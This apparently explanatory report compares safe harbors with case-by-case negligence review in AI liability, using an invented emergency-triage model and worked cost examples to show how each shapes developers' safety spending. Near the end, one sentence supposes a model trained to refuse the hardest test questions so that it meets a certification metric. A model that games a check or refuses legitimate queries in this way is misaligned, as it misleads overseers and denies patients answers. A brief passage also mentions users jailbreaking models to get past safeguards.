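# Safe Harbors versus Case-by-Case Review in AI Regulation: How Each Shapes Safety Effort

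## What is a safe harbor, and what is the alternative?

A safe harbor is a rule that gives defined legal protection to anyone who follows a stated process. The process might be an audit, a certification or a technical standard, and the protection can range from a complete bar on lawsuits to a smaller fine. Tax, employment and securities law all contain safe harbors, and legislators have proposed them for artificial intelligence. The main alternative is case-by-case review, in which a court or regulator decides from the facts of each case whether a firm behaved acceptably, usually after someone has been harmed. The choice affects safety because a firm has different reasons to spend money on precautions if it expects a court to examine everything it did than if it expects the court to look only at a certificate.

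AI policy also uses "safe harbor" for a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban outside researchers who test AI models for flaws in good faith. This report is about who pays when a flaw hurts someone, not who may look for flaws.

### One case under five kinds of protection

In an invented case, an emergency department uses an AI model to sort arriving patients by urgency. A woman comes in with nausea and back pain, the model ranks her as low priority, and she waits four hours while a heart attack damages her heart. She sues the developer, which is the company that built the model. The hospital is the deployer, because it put the model to use with patients.

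The developer holds a safety certificate from a verifier, a body that audits or certifies whether a firm has followed a required process. Nobody disputes that the developer followed the process. But its own tests had shown before release that the model underrated heart attacks in women without chest pain. A fix would have cost $300,000. The verifier's checklist had no item on unusual symptoms, and the developer released the model unchanged.

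| Legal form | What the certificate does | How the case ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | Bars the claim altogether | The judge dismisses the suit, and no jury hears about the internal tests |
| Affirmative defense | Defeats the claim if the developer proves that the certificate is valid and covers this model | The developer wins, after a dispute about the certificate |
| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court assume reasonable care until the patient proves otherwise | The patient probably wins, because the internal tests are strong evidence |
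| Compliance as evidence | Goes to the jury along with everything else | The patient probably wins, and would have a fair chance even with weaker evidence |
| Reduced penalty | Lowers a regulator's fine | The patient's claim goes ahead as if there were no certificate |

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in 2025, comes close to the first row. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that it would give developers immunity for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as physicians, use them. In return, developers would have to publish and maintain detailed documentation. They would lose the protection if their conduct was reckless or fraudulent, so the patient's lawyers would argue that releasing a model with a known flaw was reckless. Immunity in the strict sense has no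 such exception. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can also bar a claim for damages outright. But Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, say courts are reluctant to find preemption unless Congress or the regulator has spoken clearly.

Under California's SB 813, in the version that Haykel examined in August 2025, private organizations chartered by the state's attorney general would audit and certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain an affirmative defense in California suits over personal injury or property damage, but they would have to prove that defense in court. If the triage developer had withheld its internal tests from the organization that certified it, the patient might be able to challenge the certificate.

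A presumption matters most when there is little evidence. If the internal tests had never become known, the patient would probably lose under a presumption but might still win without one. Texas and Michigan have presumptions of this kind for manufacturers that comply with government safety standards (Law Journal Newsletters, 2017). The European Union's AI Act instead uses a presumption to help developers show regulators that they comply. Under Article 40, AI systems that conform to officially recognized technical standards are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so far as the standards cover them. Hurwitz and Lu think such mechanisms are unlikely to bar a claim for damages unless a law expressly says they do.

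Where no statute says otherwise, American courts treat compliance only as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms and found that compliance almost never settles a case. Courts often tell juries that it is meaningful but not conclusive. Pennsylvania is stricter in strict liability cases, where a firm can be liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the state's Supreme Court, concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government safety standards is inadmissible in such cases. A Pennsylvania jury hearing a strict liability claim over the triage model would therefore not be told about the certificate.

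Excluding evidence of compliance makes some sense, because proof of a firm's diligence seems irrelevant when its care is not at issue. But Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* (2024) points out that compliance can also work somewhat like expert testimony, by indicating that someone who knows the product judged it safe enough. She thinks whether jurors should hear this depends partly on whether they can tell how much that judgment is worth. Most states do admit the evidence.

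The weakest protection affects only the fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the AI Act's fines for "providers" (developers) of general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which other products run, can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the firm made under a code of practice. If the triage system ran on such a model, a commitment like this might reduce the model developer's fine, but it would not affect the patient's own claim.

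### What a court examines when there is no safe harbor

Most claims over an AI system's errors would involve negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A firm cannot show reasonable care just by pointing to what its competitors do. Hurwitz and Lu treat *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, as the starting point on industry custom. In that case, tugboats without radio receivers missed warnings of an approaching storm. Although not all tugs carried radios, Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

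Hand put the underlying idea into algebra fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Hand went through decisions on absent attendants going back to 1843 and concluded that they yielded "no general rule", because the danger varied with the weather and with how crowded the harbor was. The owner's duty depended instead on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when

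*B* < *P* × *L*.

The court gave no figures. It held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse, and it reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

Suppose the triage model handles 500,000 patients in the year before the next version replaces it. The flaw causes a serious delay for four patients in a million, and each delay does $400,000 of harm to the patient. The expected loss is therefore $800,000, from two serious delays. The fix would have cost $300,000, less than the expected loss, so the developer was negligent. If the fix had cost $2 million, the developer would not have been negligent, even though the damage to the woman's heart would have been the same. A real court would have to estimate all these numbers after the event, with expert witnesses on each side, and a firm's uncertainty about the result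 can change how much care it takes.

*B* is the burden of care, meaning the money, time or delay a firm accepts to make harm less likely or less severe. Retraining the triage model and waiting a month to run more tests are both examples of care. Activity level is how much of a risky activity the firm undertakes, as distinct from how carefully it does so. The developer's activity level could be the number of hospitals it sells to, and the hospital's could be the number of patients it sends through the model. If the number of patients doubles and the model stays the same, expected harm doubles.

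*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects to this arithmetic because it adds up burdens and losses across many people. The article proposes comparing individuals in pairs instead, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who bears the highest expected loss. The triage example gives the objection some force, because the expected loss of $1.60 per patient is an average, and nearly all of the risk falls on women who are having heart attacks without chest pain.

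The patient could also base her claim on the product rather than on the developer's conduct. Many courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether a design is defective. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law teaching text, gives the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under this version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". In the triage case, the alternative is the retrained model. Under the New Jersey Courts' jury instructions, jurors must still consider whether a technically feasible alternative was reasonable in the circumstances.

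Haykel notes that American courts have typically classed standalone software as a service and kept it outside product liability. By contrast, the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product.

Regulators also apply open-ended tests. American workplace safety law imposes a general duty to keep the workplace safe and leaves employers some freedom in how they do it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. When the agency reviews a firm's safeguards, it usually asks whether they were reasonable given the risk and the cost of doing better. A regulator with such a power would ask much the same questions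 about the triage model as a jury would, but it could ask them before any patient was harmed. Its case would normally end in an order or a settlement with the agency rather than in damages for the woman in the waiting room.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars usually discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines the difference purely by timing. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court fixes the content of a standard afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was hazardous.

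Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to investigate every substance in advance, including those that nobody will ever spill. They are easier to apply, because firms and courts can look up the answer on the list. Under a standard, each firm must guess what a court will decide, and each court must work it out. A rule therefore saves work overall when the same question comes up often. If forty developers sell triage models, a rule listing the symptoms a model needs testing on saves each developer, and then a series of juries, from working them out separately.

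This argument is weaker for AI because the rule-writers have so little experience to draw on. Hurwitz and Lu observe that safety standards for older technologies mostly followed decades of accidents and litigation, while those for AI are arriving before engineers have settled on norms or seen many accidents. In the triage case, for example, the checklist failed because its drafters had not thought of heart attacks without chest pain, and the developer found the problem only by testing.

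Kaplow adds that the distinction between rules and standards is one of degree, and that it depends more on what people know in advance than on how the law is worded. If everyone expects judges to rely on a particular government study of dangerous substances, a vague ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a rule. By the same reasoning, a duty of reasonable care would become more rule-like if AI developers came to expect courts to follow a published risk framework. Kaplow also separates when the law's content is settled from how detailed it is. Rules can be more detailed than standards, though people tend to assume the opposite. A tax code, for example, makes far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to decide a fair tax bill.

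The word "standard" can be confusing here. A technical standard, such as an engineering body's specification for testing software, is closer to what Kaplow calls a rule, because it sets out in advance what firms should do.

### A rule with only one side

An ordinary rule, such as a speed limit, sorts conduct into legal and illegal. A safe harbor identifies only some of the legal conduct. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) describes it as a rule that treats certain facts as complying with the law and is "otherwise silent". Morse's example, in Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), is E-Verify, a federal database that more than a million American employers use each year to check whether new employees may legally work. An employer that checks the database faces no penalty if an employee later turns out to be ineligible. But a person missing from the database may still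 be eligible, and can prove that with a green card.

Complying with a safe harbor protects a firm, but a firm that does not comply is not necessarily liable. A triage developer does not break the law by lacking a certificate. It faces an ordinary negligence case, which it may win. A safe harbor therefore exempts some firms from case-by-case review and leaves the rest subject to it.

Much of safety law is one-sided in the opposite direction. Under the Restatement's rule, as Law Journal Newsletters quotes it, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, but a product that complies may still be found defective. The European Union's directive, which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, takes a milder approach. If a claimant shows that a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of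 damage she suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective, but the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A manufacturer that met every requirement gets no matching presumption. It has other complete defenses, such as that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but compliance is a defense only where the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Michigan's statute has the reverse arrangement, in which a manufacturer's breach of a government safety standard raises no presumption of negligence.

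A safe harbor doesn't prohibit conduct outside it, but it can still do damage because people treat its edge as a legal limit. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. Over the next decade, Texas Law reports, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Administrators wanted to avoid audits, and children who needed help lost out. A hospital's purchasing department could easily treat an AI safety certificate the same way and reject every model without one, including a well-tested model from a developer too small to afford the audit.

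## How much care do firms take when courts judge each case afterwards?

A firm deciding how much to spend on safety has to guess what a court will later think of the decision. If firms could guess perfectly, negligence law would work well. Suppose every court required firms to keep adding precautions until another dollar of care would save less than a dollar of expected harm. A firm that did less would have to pay for the accidents it caused, which would cost it more than the missing precautions. A firm that met the requirement would owe nothing and gain nothing by doing more, so firms would take exactly the required care.

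In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) found that firms may take too much or too little care when they do not know where courts will set the requirement. A firm may spend too much on precautions because each one lowers the chance that a court will hold it liable. But it may spend too little because it might escape liability despite being careless, and so bears only part of the harm it causes.

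### Three invented firms

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm can spend up to $5 million on care to reduce the chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. Firms A and B face negligence claims, and the table gives the chance that a court would hold each of them liable after an accident. Firm C is strictly liable, so it must pay for an accident however careful it was, but it has only $15 million. A firm's expected cost is what it spends on care plus the damages it can expect to pay. The lowest figure in each cost column is in bold.

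| Spent on care | Chance of accident | Care plus expected harm | A: chance of liability | A: expected cost | B: chance of liability | B: expected cost | C: expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 10% | $10.00m | 100% | $10.00m | 30% | $3.00m | **$1.50m** |
| $1m | 7% | $8.00m | 100% | $8.00m | 25% | **$2.75m** | $2.05m |
| $2m | 5% | $7.00m | 90% | $6.50m | 20% | $3.00m | $2.75m |
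| $3m | 3.5% | **$6.50m** | 60% | $5.10m | 15% | $3.53m | $3.53m |
| $4m | 2.8% | $6.80m | 10% | **$4.28m** | 10% | $4.28m | $4.42m |
| $5m | 2.4% | $7.40m | 0% | $5.00m | 5% | $5.12m | $5.36m |

Society does best when the firm spends $3 million. A fourth million would reduce expected harm by only $700,000.

Firm A spends the fourth million anyway, because doing so cuts its expected damages by $1.82 million. Only $420,000 of that saving comes from fewer accidents. The other $1.4 million comes from cutting the chance of losing in court from 60% to 10%.

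Firm B spends $1 million on safety and stops there because victims can rarely prove it was at fault. Spending a second million would reduce expected harm by $2 million but would save the firm only $750,000 in expected liability.

Firm C spends nothing on care. Its first $1 million would reduce expected harm by $3 million, but the firm can never lose more than $15 million, so its own expected payments would fall by only $450,000.

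### When uncertainty raises care and when it lowers it

Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *q*(*x*) the chance of liability after one, and *h* the harm. Society wants the lowest value of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but the firm wants the lowest value of *x* + *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)*h*. Calfee and Craswell's condition, rewritten in these terms, is that a firm at the socially best level of care will want to spend more if

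−*q*′(*x*) × *p*(*x*) × *h* > −*p*′(*x*) × [1 − *q*(*x*)] × *h*.

The left side is what the firm gains because extra care improves its odds in court. The right side is the part of the reduction in harm that doesn't benefit the firm, because it would not have had to pay for that harm. For firm A's fourth million, the left side is about $1.4 million and the right side is $280,000. For firm B's third million, the left side is $175,000 and the right side is $1.2 million.

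Firms are likely to take too much care when courts mostly agree on what they require, because a little more spending can then move a firm from probably liable to probably not liable. They are also likely to take too much when a lot of expected harm remains even at the best level of care, because avoiding liability is then worth more. Firms that dislike risk lean further towards too much care. Firms are likely to take too little care when courts' views vary widely, or when the best level of care almost eliminates the danger. Neither outcome requires biased courts. Calfee and Craswell show that firms can overspend even if courts are as likely to ask for too little care as for too much.

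In *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, Schwartz (1998) concludes that firms usually take too much care unless courts' mistakes vary a great deal. But Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts make these mistakes or how firms respond to them, so the theory predicts the direction of each effect better than its size. The theory also assumes that firms can adjust their care in small steps. If a firm can only choose whether to comply, mistakes in either direction make complying less attractive.

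The legal scholars Kahan and Grady, whose work Schwartz describes, doubt that courts cause excessive care. Kahan imagines a cricket ground where the best height for a fence is ten feet, but courts wrongly demand eleven. An eleven-foot fence would not stop a ball that passes at twenty feet, so an owner with a ten-foot fence should not have to pay for the harm that ball does. The owner is then liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, and builds ten feet because those balls do less harm than the extra foot of fence would cost. The same rule would bring firm A's care down to the right level. If the firm paid only for harm that the required care would have prevented, its expected cost would be $3.46 million if it spent $3 million on care and $4.04 million if it spent $4 million.

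Schwartz thinks courts may follow this rule when they can tell which injuries the missing care would have prevented, and make the firm pay for all the harm when they cannot. Both situations could arise in AI cases. In the triage case, experts could run the woman's symptoms through a retrained model and see whether it ranked her as urgent. If her complaint were that the developer should have tested for another month, nobody could say with much confidence what the extra month would have found.

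Uncertainty can also do some good. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that a single, known requirement leads firms with very different costs to take the same care. A developer that could cheaply make its model much safer has no legal reason to exceed the requirement. When firms don't know exactly what the requirement is, that developer will take more care than one with higher costs, which is better for society. Firms may also judge what is reasonable from their own experience, so one that finds a precaution cheap will expect courts to require it.

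Many firms would still rather have certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, say large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. This suggests that a developer in firm A's position might accept quite a demanding process in return for a safe harbor.

### The savings from checking only after harm

Another advantage of case-by-case review is that courts never have to look at most firms. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so each system prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500.

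A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court checks only those that have a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers has a 4% chance of a fire that would bring $100,000 in damages, so it can expect to pay $4,000 and installs sprinklers to avoid this. Only one restaurant in a hundred then has a fire, so if each court check also costs $500, the average is $5 per restaurant.

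The regulator could save money by inspecting at random. If the fine were also $100,000, the regulator would need to inspect 2% of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10. Courts are still cheaper, because the chance of a court case depends on whether the restaurant has sprinklers. It is 4% without sprinklers and 1% with them, whereas a random inspection is equally likely either way.

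Shavell assumes that a check costs the same whether a regulator or a court does it, which favors courts. On these numbers, if every fire led to a lawsuit, courts would lose their advantage over random inspections once a case cost more than $1,000, twice as much as an inspection, but would keep it over universal inspections until a case cost $50,000. A lawsuit over an AI model, with expert witnesses on both sides, could easily cost more than twice as much as an audit. The argument for courts is therefore stronger against certification schemes that audit every participating developer than against spot checks.

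Because courts examine so few firms, they can examine each one closely. A fire code can require sprinklers, but it can hardly cover every paper decoration hung too close to a halogen lamp. Shavell argues that regulators may omit a precaution because it is not worth checking for everywhere, rather than because they decided it was unnecessary. He concludes that complying with regulations should not protect a firm from negligence claims. The verifier's checklist in the triage case, which has no item on unusual symptoms, would be an example of such an omission.

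Shavell would still use regulation alongside liability, because lawsuits deter firms less when victims cannot prove what caused their injuries or when firms cannot pay damages.

### Which developers resemble firm A?

A large developer that sells a model for a specific purpose, such as triage, probably comes closest to firm A. It has plenty to lose, and its test results and design records would show a court what it knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes comparing such a firm with a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field. A court could then ask how robust the model's safeguards were, whether the developer arranged for human oversight, and what constraints it chose in training.

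*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety commitments already carry legal weight in the United States. When companies that build the most advanced AI models acknowledge catastrophic risks and promise precautions, they strengthen the case that reasonable care includes those precautions. Many of these companies may therefore be open to negligence claims.

Juries may also hold these companies to a higher standard than they would hold a person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI, cites earlier research by Hans in which jurors treated corporations this way. Hindsight could make juries stricter still, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A jury may therefore think a risk was obvious when careful engineers had reason to think it remote.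 Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, includes hindsight bias among the errors of judgment that may affect standards differently from rules.

Suppose hindsight led courts to demand $1 million more care from firm A. Its chance of liability would become 90% at $3 million of care, 60% at $4 million and 10% at $5 million. It would then spend $5 million. But if hindsight were so strong that courts found fault after every accident, firm A would go back to spending $3 million, because extra care would no longer help it in court.

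A developer can also make itself harder to sue without making anyone safer. If claimants can use its tests and promises against it, it has some reason to test and promise less. The triage developer, for example, would have had a stronger legal position if it had never looked for the flaw.

Large developers might influence what courts require. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that sets its requirement only after seeing what firms have done. If there is just one large firm and later changes are expensive, that firm does little at first because it knows the regulator will then not think it worthwhile to insist on more. Their example is bank capital requirements, but frontier AI also has only a few large firms, and courts consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable. This strategy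 has limits, since the court in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* was willing to find common practice inadequate.

### Which developers resemble firm B?

Firm B is more like a developer whose general-purpose model harms people through a chain of other people's choices. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why fault may be hard to prove in such cases. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may do harm in ways that are hard to predict. If a user gets around a model's safeguards, or "jailbreaks" it, the developer can also argue that the user caused the harm. To succeed, it would have to prove who the user was and that they jailbroke the model. It might also have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient, which would give it some reason to invest in them.

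Courts could make fault easier to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests using *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine for accidents that normally happen only through negligence. The court presumes that the defendant was careless unless the defendant shows otherwise. Courts already use the doctrine this way in many medical malpractice and product cases where direct evidence is scarce. Firm B would spend $2 million if the doctrine doubled its chance of liability at every level of care, and $3 million, the right amount, if the doctrine tripled that chance.

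Higher damages would have the same effect, but they are easy to set too high. The traditional advice is to divide damages by the chance of punishment. At $3 million of care, firm B has a 15% chance of liability, so its damages would rise nearly sevenfold. Calfee and Craswell show that this increase is too large when extra care also lowers a firm's chance of being held liable. In the example, the increase would make firm B spend the full $5 million on care, when triple damages would have been enough.

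### Which developers resemble firm C?

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court might order it to. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that under strict liability, a firm takes no care if its assets are below a certain threshold, and above that threshold its care increases with its assets. Firm C would need about $33 million in assets before it spent anything on care, and about $67 million before it spent the right amount, $3 million.

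The problem is milder under negligence if the requirement is clear. A firm with just over $30 million would meet a known requirement of $3 million, because that would free it from liability. Under strict liability, the same spending would only make an accident less likely. Firm C has too little money for either rule to work.

Insurance alone does not solve the problem. Firm C has little reason to buy cover for the full $100 million, because 85% of its premium would pay for losses that it could never have paid anyway. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can see how careful each firm is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, full cover removes the firm's remaining reason to be careful.

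Small AI startups are the most obvious counterparts to firm C. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that most of their value lies in algorithms, brands and staff, which creditors may struggle to turn into cash if the company fails. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much themselves. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion and still counted as a startup.

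Even the richest developer could end up like firm C, whose assets cover 15% of the harm it might do, if the harm were large enough. A company with $300 billion would be in that position if its model caused a $2 trillion catastrophe. Kotowski and colleagues make a similar point about banks, whose risk-taking can endanger the whole economy and do more damage than they could pay for. Insurance would not fill the gap. Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and to cap what they pay on any single claim. Some AI experts also think advanced AI could cause human extinction, after which no lawsuit would be possible.

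## How much care do firms take when following a process gives immunity?

Firms face a simpler decision under immunity than under negligence. A firm will join the safe harbor when following the process costs less than its cheapest option outside, counting both care and expected damages. Among the three invented firms, that option costs $4.28 million for A, which overspends to avoid liability; $2.75 million for B, whose victims can rarely prove fault; and $1.5 million for C, which has little to lose.

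### Strict harbors and wide participation

Suppose a firm earns immunity by spending $2 million on certified care. Firm A joins the safe harbor and cuts its care from $4 million to $2 million, which raises the harm it can expect to cause from $2.8 million to $5 million. Firm B also joins and raises its care from $1 million to $2 million, which lowers its expected harm from $7 million to $5 million. Firm C stays outside and spends nothing, because joining would cost $2 million and the risk it would escape costs it only $1.5 million.

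If immunity costs $3 million instead, A moves to the level of care that is best for society, but B now finds it cheaper to forgo immunity and spend $1 million.

The table compares several prices. The last column adds up care and expected harm for all three firms. The rows for $1.4 million and $2.7 million assume that the chance of an accident falls at a constant rate between the whole-million steps.

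| Price of immunity | A's care | B's care | C's care | Total care plus expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harbor | $4m | $1m | $0 | $24.8m |
| $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m | $1.4m | $22.8m |
| $2m | $2m | $2m | $0 | $24.0m |
| $2.7m | $2.7m | $2.7m | $0 | $23.3m |
| $3m | $3m | $1m | $0 | $24.5m |
| $4m | $4m | $1m | $0 | $24.8m |

A stricter harbor makes each firm that joins take more care, but a firm won't join if the harbor is too strict. The cheapest harbor does best here because it is the only one that C will join, and a firm's first precautions prevent the most harm. That result depends on the mix of firms. With ten firms like A and one each of the others, the $1.4 million harbor would be worse than no harbor ($91.2 million against $86 million), and the $3 million harbor would be the best in the table. A legislature would need to know how much care firms already take before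 it could set the price sensibly.

Part of what a firm pays to qualify for immunity, such as the audit fee, does not improve safety. If the verifier charged $800,000 for its audit on top of the $2 million of care, B would stay out of the safe harbor.

Whether firms join also depends on the liability they expect outside the harbor. If courts became twice as likely to hold B liable at every level of care, B's cheapest option outside would cost $4 million, so it would join the $3 million harbor. If a law offered a harbor but also made ordinary claims harder to win, fewer firms would join because fewer would need the protection.

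*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for private bodies to oversee the most advanced AI, calls a full safe harbor the ideal incentive for developers to join, but allows for weaker protection. The harbor would cover only tort claims over harm from users' misuse of a model. Developers like firm B rarely lose such claims, so they would gain the least from joining. B is the firm that needs to take more care, yet in the $2 million scheme it gains $750,000 while A gains $2.28 million.

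### Gathering at the edge

Firms A and B start on opposite sides of the $2 million line and both end up on it. The legal scholar Susan Morse has studied this pattern. In one of her examples, which Texas Law reports, the government will not question a lobbyist who spends up to $10 on food and drink for a public official, so lobbyists will tend to spend $10, "no more and no less". During eight years as a tax lawyer, Morse also saw clients adjust the terms of mergers to fit a safe harbor, though the law did not require them to.

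The attraction comes from a sudden jump in what the firm gains. At $2 million of care, Firm A's expected cost is $6.5 million without immunity and $2 million with it, so the last dollar needed to earn the certificate saves the firm $4.5 million, while the next dollar saves it nothing. *Buenas Notches*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, calls such jumps "notches" and gives examples from fields other than law. Charities, for instance, publish donors' names under titles such as "founder" according to the size of the gift. A donor who is a few dollars short of a title has a good reason to add them, but little reason to give more after reaching it.

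Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied an Italian policy that told small firms and self-employed people how much revenue they had to declare to lower their audit risk. In more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016, declared revenues bunched on the low-risk side of the thresholds. The researchers estimate that disclosing the thresholds raised declared revenues by an average of 6.3% to 7.7% compared with keeping them secret, so increases outweighed any decreases. This is encouraging for safe harbors, but the tax thresholds were based on declared revenue, which is what a tax authority wants to increase, while an AI certificate can measure only part of what makes a model safe.

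Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, calls a rule that marks out only forbidden conduct a "sure shipwreck". According to a Dalhousie University notice summarizing her argument, such a rule creates different incentives from a safe harbor. If the lobbying rule said only that spending more than $50 was always illegal, lobbyists would stay below $50, but one who usually spent $4 would have no reason to spend more. Someone who spent $30 might still have to justify it.

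Suppose a law created a "sure shipwreck" by making every firm that spent less than $3 million on care automatically liable for an accident, and left courts to judge the rest as before. Firm B would raise its care from $1 million to $3 million, even if victims could not always prove the breach, as long as falling short gave it more than about a 36% chance of having to pay. Firm A would stay at $4 million because it would gain nothing by cutting its care to $3 million. Firm C would ignore the rule because it already expects to pay for any accident with everything it has. The three firms' total would be $23.3 million, compared with $24.5 million under the $3 million harbor. Only the $1.4 million harbor does better, because Firm C joins it.

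However, the sure shipwreck gives careful firms no certainty. Firm A would still overspend by $1 million, and a developer that wanted to know in advance whether its testing was adequate would learn only that it was not automatically inadequate.

### The precautions that the process leaves out

So far the example has treated care as a single sum of money, but a real process lists particular precautions, and immunity rewards only those. In the triage case, a $300,000 fix would have prevented $800,000 of expected harm, but the problem was not on the verifier's checklist. With immunity, the fix would have saved the developer nothing in damages. Without it, the developer would have saved money by making the fix if it thought its chance of being held liable for each injury was above 37.5%.

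Immunity can only remove an incentive that already existed. If the same developer had thought its chance of liability was 15%, the fix would have saved it $120,000, too little to justify paying for the fix even without a certificate. The loss of unlisted precautions is therefore greatest among firms that take liability seriously, which also have the most to gain from joining.

Joining can also draw money away from better precautions. In the calculations above, $2 million of certified care is as effective as $2 million that the firm spends as it thinks best. If certified care instead reduced the chance of an accident only to 7%, which firm B already achieves with $1 million, joining would double B's spending without making an accident less likely.

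Some of that money might go on paperwork. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which discusses the European Union's AI Act, points out that adding documentation to a process the developer controls does not necessarily provide independent verification. A developer might have excellent records of tests it chose because it expected to pass them.

Even when a process measures something worthwhile, firms may reach the target in ways nobody intended. In the 1990s, as Texas Law describes, the US Department of Education gave colleges a safe harbor under Title IX, the federal law on sex discrimination in education. A college qualified if women made up about the same share of its athletes as of its students. The rule encouraged colleges to create places for women, but some also cut men's teams, usually in sports with few powerful supporters, such as wrestling and gymnastics. Similarly,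 a developer required to reduce its model's rate of dangerous errors on a set of test questions might train the model to refuse the hardest ones, including those a patient most needed answered.

Lawyers can also relabel conduct to fit a safe harbor without changing it. US bankruptcy law has a safe harbor for certain financial contracts, and an account in the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2025) describes law firms advising clients to call many ordinary contracts swaps or forward contracts so that the safe harbor will cover them. An AI safe harbor that applied only to "decision support" would give developers a reason to use that phrase for products that in practice make the decision.

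Firms have reasons to take care besides the threat of lawsuits. Hospitals may refuse to buy a model with a bad record, and a developer may not want to hurt anyone. An exception for reckless conduct, like the one in the RISE Act, would also keep some legal pressure on a firm that knew about a flaw. But it might do little about flaws the firm had not yet found, and a firm with immunity has less reason to look for them.

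One response is to make searching for flaws part of the process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes conditional safe harbors, modeled on existing schemes. A firm can receive immunity or a reduced penalty if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith violations can fall outside the protection. If such a scheme treated a known flaw as a violation, the triage developer would have had to report what its tests found and retrain the model. It would also have had less to fear from running those tests. The scheme would still depend on how thoroughly the auditors searched for flaws.

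### Useful products that firms never launch

Another argument for immunity concerns activity level more than care. Fear of lawsuits may stop firms from offering useful products at all. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) works out when this would justify a safe harbor.

They assume that after an accident, a court can see whether a firm took a precaution but may misjudge whether the firm needed to. They also assume that a product is often worth more to society than to the firm that sells it, and that the government cannot make up the difference with a subsidy. For example, a new drug may do far more good than its maker can charge for. A regulator examines each firm before it starts and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The regulator also makes mistakes, but as a specialist it may make fewer than a court.

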